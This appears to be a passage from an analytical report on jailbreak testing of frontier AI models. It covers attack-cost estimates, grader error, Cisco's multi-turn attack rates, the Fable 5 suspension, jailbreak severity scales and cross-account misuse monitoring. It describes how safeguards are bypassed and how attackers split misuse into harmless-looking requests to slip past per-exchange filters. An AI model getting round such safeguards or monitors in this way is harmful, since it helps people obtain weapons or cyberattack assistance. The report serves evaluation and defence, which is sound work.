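The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on queries to Grok during random search, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. That is a bulk price, and an attacker who wants one jailbreak can't buy at it. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who screens variants cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes. For this attacker, a first jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini. An attacker who skips the screening would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. (These ranges leave out biology, where there was no jailbreak to price.)

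The price estimates vary by a factor of ten or so, but the ranking is more reliable because Grok was cheaper than Gemini under every set of assumptions the team tried.

The choice of measure changes which of Grok's domains looks weakest. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber, the lowest figure it mentions. But cyber is the most expensive of the four jailbroken domains in the model that estimates the cost of a first jailbreak. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just passed, both of which the model discounts.

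The technical results don't support the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. No attack was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain.

These prices leave out the risk that the developer notices the attack. With 63 successes in 1,000 variants, an attacker would need to try about 16 variants on average to find one that works on Grok. Testing each variant with eight requests in each of five domains would take about 640 harmful requests in total. A developer that reviews accounts would have many chances to close the attacker's account during this search, and opening new accounts takes time and money.

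### Biology held on all four models

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each service rejected a plain harmful request before the model produced any output. The next table shows this rate, averaged over the two halves of the request set, alongside the modelled cost of a first jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok: blocked early | Grok: first jailbreak | Gemini: blocked early | Gemini: first jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked early |
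|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

Biology is the only domain in which Grok's and Gemini's services blocked most requests early, and also the only one without a universal jailbreak. This suggests that a filter can protect a model that is otherwise easy to break. But early blocking can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked very few requests early in chemistry, nuclear subjects and explosives, yet the attacks still failed, so the model's training or a later filter must have stopped them. Grok's service blocked 39% of chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break.

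Fable 5's service blocked all 360 plain requests early. The leaderboard doesn't measure false refusals, so a model isn't ranked lower for being too strict. The July result also predates the looser biology filter of August, so it doesn't show whether that filter would work as well.

### How the grader's mistakes affect the count

There were several hundred thousand answers, too many to read by hand, so GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them. An answer counted as a success if it complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained at least half of the harmful content that FAR.AI had listed for that request. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader had missed 23.6% of the answers they judged to be successes and had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

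Failures wrongly counted as successes hardly affect the result. At that rate, an attack that never worked would score about two out of 72, far below the 54 it needs. Missed successes have a much larger effect. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes regardless of the attack, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

In cyber, the grader missed 11.4% of successes, so an attack would have to work on about 85% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so even an attack that worked on every request would score 67% on average and would reach 75% only about one time in 12.

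The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Grok 4.5 probably improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, since ten expert-chosen attacks on Grok 4.3 met the threshold there under the same rules. But the test can't establish that Grok 4.5's biology safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's.

There is reason to think that the grader misses more than 23.6%. The figure was 28.5% before FAR.AI had people review the 84 answers on which the grader and the first labeller disagreed. The reviewers, who didn't see the earlier verdicts, sided with the grader on 18 of them, which corrected some labelling mistakes. But reviewing only disagreements can't uncover answers that the grader and the labeller both got wrong.

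The other reason is that about half of the 400 answers FAR.AI sampled for Grok 4.3 and Gemini were ones the grader had counted as successes. Of the 206 it had counted as failures, people judged 58 (28%) to be successes. If the grader counted one answer in five as a success over the whole test, and 28% of the rest were also successes, it would have missed more successes than it caught. The counts for Grok and Gemini are much more likely to be too low than too high.

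The grader's miss rate is unknown for the two models that withstood the attacks, because FAR.AI didn't include either of them in the check. It did include 100 answers each from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The first labellers judged five of the GPT-5.5 answers to be successes, all of which the grader had missed, but the second review overturned all five. With no confirmed successes, a miss rate can't be calculated for these models either, though finding none in 200 answers suggests that successes against them were rare.

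Neither the grader nor the labellers checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Anthropic's tests, described earlier, showed that some disguises make a model much less accurate. Timm and colleagues expect this to matter less over time, citing newer research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

### What finding nothing can establish

No random variant was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of the variants that FAR.AI didn't draw may be. If a share *r* of all variants works, the chance of drawing 1,000 without finding one is

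(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰

With *r* at 0.3%, this is about 5%, so a true rate of 0.3% is just compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence. FAR.AI's slightly more cautious method for calculating confidence intervals gives a limit of about 0.4%. At that rate, 400,000 out of 100 million combinations would be working jailbreaks.

The limit also assumes that the test would have detected a working jailbreak. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes on these models too, an attack that works on 90% of requests would reach the 75% threshold only about one time in six. The result would then be consistent with up to about 2% of variants being that effective.

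FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same kind of calculation. It is roughly what an attacker would spend on average if working variants were as common as the result permits. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. That claim is too strong, because some attackers would find a working variant early. If one variant in 333 works, about one attacker in ten would find one within 35 tries, for about a tenth of the average cost.

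The same $14,200 appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it mostly reflects how large the test was. A test with ten times as many variants and no successes would have given a figure about ten times as high. The "hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's publicity comes from dividing this limit by a measured average.

The models still differ in how well they resist attacks of this kind. The same 500 expert-chosen variants produced 385 universal jailbreaks on one model, 231 on another and none on the other two, a difference too large to be due to chance. FAR.AI's red-teamers had attacked versions of Anthropic's filter before, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so Anthropic may already have fixed the weaknesses that some of these techniques exploit. This may explain a little of the difference.

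### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI fixed every attack in advance and excluded adaptive methods, which keep changing an attack in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that passed it.

They left out the adaptive methods because each one needs a long search against a live model, which is practical for a handful of requests but not for a sweep of 1,500 variants. This is a problem for evaluators because they have to test many attacks on several models, whereas an attacker can put all their resources into one.

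In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which is direct evidence that such searches work. The announcement came before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers may have strengthened their filters since. Even so, a filter that stops 1,500 fixed attacks may not stop a technique of this type.

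The Institute's human experts have had similar success. According to Davies, they jailbroke every frontier model they tested, although dedicated work by the developers had made this much harder. For such models, effort is a better measure than a yes-or-no result, which can't distinguish between models if all of them eventually break. An increase from hours to weeks in the time needed to break a model would still be progress. These times are only comparable, though, if similar people with similar access do the testing and stop at the same standard of success.

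### Cisco's 88%

The headline from late July is from an article by Constantin, which linked the 88% to questions about biological weapons. Cisco had published the same number two months earlier, from a test of a much wider range of harms. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models on subjects that included hate speech, profanity, specialised advice and murder. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also attacked it in conversations, where the attacker could react to a refusal and try again.

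| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The 88% is the worst of the 15 results. Conley and Chang concluded that no model eliminates the risk from persistent attackers, since conversational attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time even against the best one.

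They attribute the difference between the two columns to persistence. That is plausible for GPT-5.4 and Claude. But Amazon's models did better in conversations than on single prompts, which is odd because an attacker in a conversation could start with the single prompt. The two tests probably used different requests as well as different methods.

The percentages are also less precise than you would expect from the number of attacks. The 6,986 conversational attacks came from 1,456 conversations, so each model faced about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations. Attacks within one conversation are hardly independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points if every attack is treated as independent, but could be about 6 if each conversation counts only once. The gap between Grok and Claude is much too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences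 in the ranking could be.

Cisco's July work did concern biological weapons. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained potentially dangerous answers. The researchers needed only one successful conversation with each chatbot to establish this, so the result shows that a bypass is possible but not how often one works.

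### Why the two results are compatible

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude, while Cisco got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 11.2% of conversational attacks. The two tests differ mainly in what they count as success. Cisco counts each attack that reaches its goal, whereas FAR.AI counts an attack only if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. An attack that worked on 11.2% of those 72 requests, or about eight, would appear as a zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

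The subjects differ too. Developers put their strongest filters around weapons and cyberattacks, and a model that can be made to produce profanity may still refuse to discuss nerve agents. Conley and Chang also state that they tested the underlying models, not finished products with content filters, so their results are better evidence about refusal training than about filters. The models they tested were also older. On the other hand, unlike FAR.AI's, Cisco's attackers could adapt during a conversation.

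The harm determines which measure matters more. An 11% success rate is alarming if a single answer is enough to cause harm, as it might be for a working exploit. For a weapon that takes dozens of steps, the number of universal jailbreaks matters more.

A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, so customers who use a lower setting may have weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

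The two tests largely agree on which developers did best. Grok and Gemini were the most vulnerable in both, and the Claude and GPT models did much better. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) added a third ranking in August, with Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. Cisco and F5 sell security products and gain from worry about AI models in general, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour one developer over another. The agreement between three different methods is better evidence for the order than any one of the percentages or prices.

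That order is for models from mid-2026, which their developers have since replaced. Gray Swan's later Frontier Hazard Tracker covers newer models, including Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

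## Rating how serious a bypass is

Success rates and jailbreak counts weight every success equally, although one may have produced an insult and another a working exploit. Anthropic instead sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. In the web server example, a minor jailbreak might get the model to report a flaw that any scanner would find. A narrow one might produce an exploit for that flaw, and a universal one would also help the attacker break into the next server.

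So readers can learn very little about how serious a jailbreak is from the news that somebody has found one. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market for almost three weeks because of such news, and two weeks into the suspension people still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released the model on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. But the Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, according to Anthropic's model card, as cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Within days, the Institute had extended the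 jailbreak to tasks that the model carries out over many steps.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with identifying Jassy as the source of the warning. It is less clear why Amazon was testing the model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider but also sells competing models, so it had reasons both to play the finding down and to play it up.

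On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. CNAS calls the directive the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

The two sides describe those days differently. Anthropic says that the letter contained no details of the security concern, that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the company knew of only one potential jailbreak shared with officials. According to IBTimes UK, a source familiar with the company told Fortune that officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not mentioned a national security threat before. CNAS reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce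 Department acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", but an outsider couldn't tell from that description what the jailbreak made possible.

### What weaker models could do

In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only that Fable 5 had found a few known, minor vulnerabilities. In its longer account of 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which makes the government's alarm easier to understand.

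To judge how serious the bypass was, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. If a much weaker model produces the same output without a bypass, the output gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic names Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) as models that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit demonstration succeeded.

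However, the test is better evidence about the output than about the technique, because Amazon's researchers may have used a powerful bypass on an easy target. Checking this would require using the same technique on code with flaws that only Fable 5 can find, and seeing whether the filter still blocks the request. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique "Mythos-level" capabilities, but does not describe such a test. The vulnerabilities were also known beforehand, so the weaker models may have learned about them in training.

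Anthropic's objection to the standard the government applied is stronger. It argued that if regulators recalled any developer's model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. According to CNAS, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. By the government's standard, that should have counted as a much stronger reason for a recall.

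Anthropic's claim that nobody had disclosed a "concerning" jailbreak to it is harder to assess. The Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on long tasks, which sounds more serious than what Amazon reported. Anthropic's claim is consistent with this if the jailbreak drew only harmless or widely available answers, but CNAS doesn't describe the answers.

### Repairing the filter

In response to the finding, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

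The 99% figure refers only to the specific technique in the report. A classifier trained on a set of reported prompts may block nearly all of them and still miss many variations. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, and also test them on other companies' models.

An evaluator of such a repair would therefore want to know how many variants it blocks that were not in its training data, and the false-refusal rate on a fixed set of legitimate requests before and after the change. Anthropic gives neither figure, saying only that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This was to be expected because, by Anthropic's own account, the disputed behaviour was routine defensive work, and a classifier that blocks it will also block programmers who make similar requests.

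In June, Anthropic had also tightened its filter partly to catch requests to search for vulnerabilities, which its rules for Fable 5.1 permitted in September. This may have been a reasonable way to get the model back, but it makes the repair a poor example of a proportionate response to the risk.

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, but the account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic doesn't claim. If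 CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the suspension is hard to justify on technical grounds.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

Anthropic then opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it would notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for independent testing, and have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers to find and fix weaknesses at scale. Amazon's chief executive could telephone the Treasury Secretary, but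 an independent researcher with the same finding would have had far fewer options.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating such findings, on which it was working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. They run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

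- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that mixes good and bad results scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
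- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it. The skill that counts here is skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

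The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and on such a scale adding is a sensible way to combine the axes. Suppose that one more point on any axis multiplies the risk by *k*. Then

risk = constant × *k*^(*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*)

where *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* are the scores for gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability. With *k* at 2, a technique that rises two points on discoverability because somebody posts it online becomes four times as serious, whatever its other scores.

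The formula gives the wrong answer when a jailbreak provides no capability gain. A well-known trick that makes a model recite a public manual could score high for breadth, ease and discoverability without helping anyone. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that stops the scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 if capability gain is zero. For a broad, easy and public jailbreak, the choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain then matters more than any other decision the rater makes.

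A rater can set the final level above the calculated one but not below it. Anthropic's reasons for setting it higher include that developers can't mitigate the jailbreak soon, that the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings, and that a single output is dangerous enough by itself.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and therefore be rated CJS-0. The actual response was a worldwide suspension, followed by a stricter filter. An agreed scale might have prevented this, but only if the government had accepted Anthropic's score.

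### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the role of the baseline with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes for the example that no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth, which lowers the total. But Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example of an output that justifies raising the level, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

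Suppose a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A real rater would not have hindsight. If a weaker model reproduces an output, the gain is clearly small, but when eight weaker models fail, either the gain is large or the testers may have prompted them badly. A cautious rater would score the gain as high until someone shows otherwise, but a developer rating its own product has an incentive to score it low.

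### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. Many of the same people were probably involved in both, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google also belong to the Forum.

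| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Capability gain: 4 for expert-level output or a great help to experts | Capability gain: 3 if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| How widely it works | Breadth: 0 for a single vulnerability | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
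| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization: high if a single prompt is enough | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert has to steer, 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack |
| How easy it is to get | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or stays confidential | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
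| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Floor and ceiling for the other scores |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the other two as likelihood. Its main change is to give capability gain a larger role. Two invented jailbreaks, scored in the order of the table, illustrate the effect. The first is a public trick that lets anyone do slightly more than before, with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3. The second gives a few experts everything an unprotected model can do, with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0. Adding the scores gives the trick 10 points and the expert method 5, which seems the wrong way round if the model is very capable. Using capability gain as a ceiling would limit the trick's rating, and using it as a floor would raise the expert method's. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the exact formula, so the size of the correction is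 unclear.

The two ends of the Forum's gain axis use different comparisons. A score of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, while a 3 means the jailbroken model performs like one without safeguards. Fully jailbreaking a weak model could meet both definitions. Presumably the rater should choose 0, since the framework is about what attackers gain, but a comment period should clear up this ambiguity.

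The Forum still expects developers to deal with jailbreaks rated 0, through usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. A useful test would be to have several companies rate the same jailbreaks independently. If one rater scores a jailbreak one point higher than another does on each axis, their totals differ by four out of a possible 12.

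### Developers grading their own failures

Resilient Cyber compares these scales to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The essay warns that a jailbreak scale owned by the developers will have the credibility problem of software vendors who rate their own flaws. It would prefer an independent body, such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The essay's author is a founding member of that project and says so.)

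The objection is strongest for capability gain. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated score is a safeguard, but it has no effect if the developer can decide that the gain is zero. Publishing the comparison with other models, as Anthropic did for the Amazon tasks, gives outsiders much more to check than announcing only a CJS level would.

CNAS wants the government to do the rating, through CAISI and the National Security Agency. It proposes rating a jailbreak on universality, depth, what it unlocks and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Neither of the developers' scales has a separate axis for depth, and one would have distinguished the Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 from one that works only on single questions. But in June a government acted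 on its own assessment of a jailbreak and gave the developer no written evidence, so moving the rating to officials wouldn't by itself make it more trustworthy, and officials would also need to publish their reasons.

Another criticism from Resilient Cyber draws on twenty years of CVSS, whose scores describe a flaw in isolation, regardless of whether anyone exploits it or what the affected system can reach. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for fixing flaws with a method based on more of the context. Likewise, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so businesses that use the model would have to adjust the rating themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

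### A baseline that moves

The difficulty of choosing a baseline predates both scales. In June 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* called it "an open question" that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. Both scales now use whatever is available at the time of the rating as the baseline. A rating therefore goes out of date, and it is hard to interpret without its date and the list of tools used for comparison.

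This approach can also hide a steady increase in danger. Suppose each new model is 20% better at cyberattacks than anything else available, and competitors catch up before the next one appears. Every jailbreak would get a low score for capability gain, yet after four releases the models would be about twice as capable as at the start. Each developer could truthfully say that jailbreaks of its models added little, even if together they had made attacks much easier.

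A jailbreak that works on every leading model causes a similar problem. If jailbroken competitors count as available tools, each developer can claim zero gain because the attacker could have used another company's model. FAR.AI estimated the cost of a first cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at about $206, so whether the baseline should include that model's full abilities is a practical question. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* would instead give a jailbreak a higher score for working on many companies' models. The share of vendors affected makes up 25% of the score, the share of models 15%, and the range of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to and the quality of the answers 30% each. The score leaves out capability gain, so it can't distinguish dangerous answers from merely forbidden ones. Developers could measure capability gain to judge what attackers gain and use 0DIN's score to find weaknesses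 they share with other developers.

### Whether the scale would suit biology

Both scales are for cyber jailbreaks. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists separate papers on biosafety thresholds and advanced cyber risks, though it also lists a brief on multilingual testing that covers both fields. Some of the axes would transfer easily to biology. For example, a public jailbreak is easier to obtain than a secret one in any field.

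Capability gain would be much harder to score in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer and check whether a weaker model's version also works. A biology rater should not grow a dangerous pathogen to compare two models' instructions, so they would have to rely on expert judgment or safer substitute tasks.

Breadth would need a different definition. An attacker who can already do most of the work may need help with only one difficult step, and a jailbreak that gives that help would look narrow. Under the Forum's definition, even a jailbreak that helped with every step of making one biological weapon might not get the top score for scope, because all the steps belong to a single kind of attack.

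The Log4Shell example would also work out differently for a virus. Once the Log4Shell flaw was public, defenders could patch it and scanners could find it, so an attacker who learned about it later gained little. Defenders have no comparable patch when a dangerous property of a virus is published. If a jailbreak revealed that property again, the capability gain might still be zero, but the danger would remain, and a rater would be wrong to treat the low score as reassurance.

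## Using AI to find misuse across conversations and accounts

People can misuse a model without a jailbreak if each of their requests looks harmless. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic concedes that each request seemed mundane. The purpose became clear only because the manager also used Claude to write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have had no reason to block the price enquiries.

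In some operations, the harm isn't visible in any conversation. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged for messages. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar problem with accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian influence network. Their users had ChatGPT translate texts and write batches of short comments, which seemingly unrelated accounts then posted on X and Telegram.

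An operation can also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A developer that examines everything an account has ever sent may therefore still have only part of the evidence.

### From a conversation to a ban

Developers therefore add monitors that look across conversations. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists "offline monitoring" separately from real-time classifiers, and OpenAI runs such monitors too. Two older Anthropic publications explain the methods in more detail.

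*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method that Anthropic built for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from a tester or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers, and only the wider pattern of activity can distinguish the two. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then write a report on everything the user did, with a harm rating and references to the most informative interactions.

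Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These are good results, but for a user with 300 interactions, 2% means about six summaries that leave out something important. These are more likely to be the summaries of harmful requests if an attacker disguises those requests. Sumers and colleagues also call the reports on whole users highly reliable, but publish no figures for them.

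The summarising model can flag things that nobody listed in advance, unlike a classifier trained on fixed categories. For example, Anthropic's monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not explicitly mentioned them. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to monitor for potentially harmful cyber activity.

The next step is to group similar activity from different accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model notes the topic of each conversation, software groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and description for each group. In one group, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed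 them.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Those conversations weren't written to hide their subject, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Clio would categorize disguised misuse. Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A lone attacker working on a weapon is more likely to be found through a summary of their account.

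Investigators also link accounts by technical traces. Anthropic found that one account's logins came through the same proxy servers as those of a group of accounts the company had already banned. Such links don't prove that every linked account was used for the misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to Russian developers of an armed drone swarm, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

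### Scoring an account over time

The simplest score is the number of times an account has triggered the filter. Suppose one of 100,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and the filter has the error rates from the earlier example of ten million exchanges. If the filter flags an account's first request, there is a 1.9% chance that the account belongs to the attacker. If it also flags the second request, the chance rises to 97%.

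That calculation assumes that innocent users trigger the filter independently and equally often, which they don't. If a virologist's legitimate questions trigger it 5% of the time, two flags in a row mean only about a 0.4% chance that the user is an attacker, assuming that attackers are no more common among virologists than elsewhere. Counting flags would therefore turn up many specialists who ask a lot of legitimate questions. It would also miss an attacker who split a project into pieces too harmless to trigger the filter.

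A better score has to consider what the user is doing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a 100-point score that Anthropic developed for cyber misuse. Up to 35 points are for the threat the user poses, including how clear the intent is, how skilled the user seems and whether the account tries to avoid detection. Up to 35 are for how much the model can contribute to the harm and how far the interface lets the user automate it, and up to 30 are for the actual or potential consequences. The score combines results from Anthropic's classifiers, a model's assessment of the user's skill and information from outside the company.

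A human reviewer makes the next decision. In the process that Sumers and colleagues describe, the reviewer reads the report on the user and, if it suggests a violation, checks the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. A model chose the citations, so the reviewer needs the random sample to tell whether they are typical. Anthropic then warns the user or bans the account. In 2024 it took no automatic action based only on Clio's groups, because that could have blocked innocent users whose conversations resembled an attacker's.

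Some investigations begin with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp exposed a Cambodian fraud network using ChatGPT. Anthropic also takes leads from intelligence partners and public sources. After a ban, both companies share findings with other firms, which can help when an attacker uses several models.

### Why an AI does the first reading

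The hypothetical service from the start of this report produced 5,095 flags a day, of which only 95 were correct because harmful traffic was so rare. Reading all the flags at five minutes each would take about 425 hours a day, or the full working day of 53 reviewers. Because the service also runs at weekends, it would need about 74 reviewers working five days a week, before allowing for holidays and breaks.

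An AI used as the second check in that example would leave about 190 flags, 90 of them correct, which two people could read in a day. (Whether AI help also makes the reviewers more accurate is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

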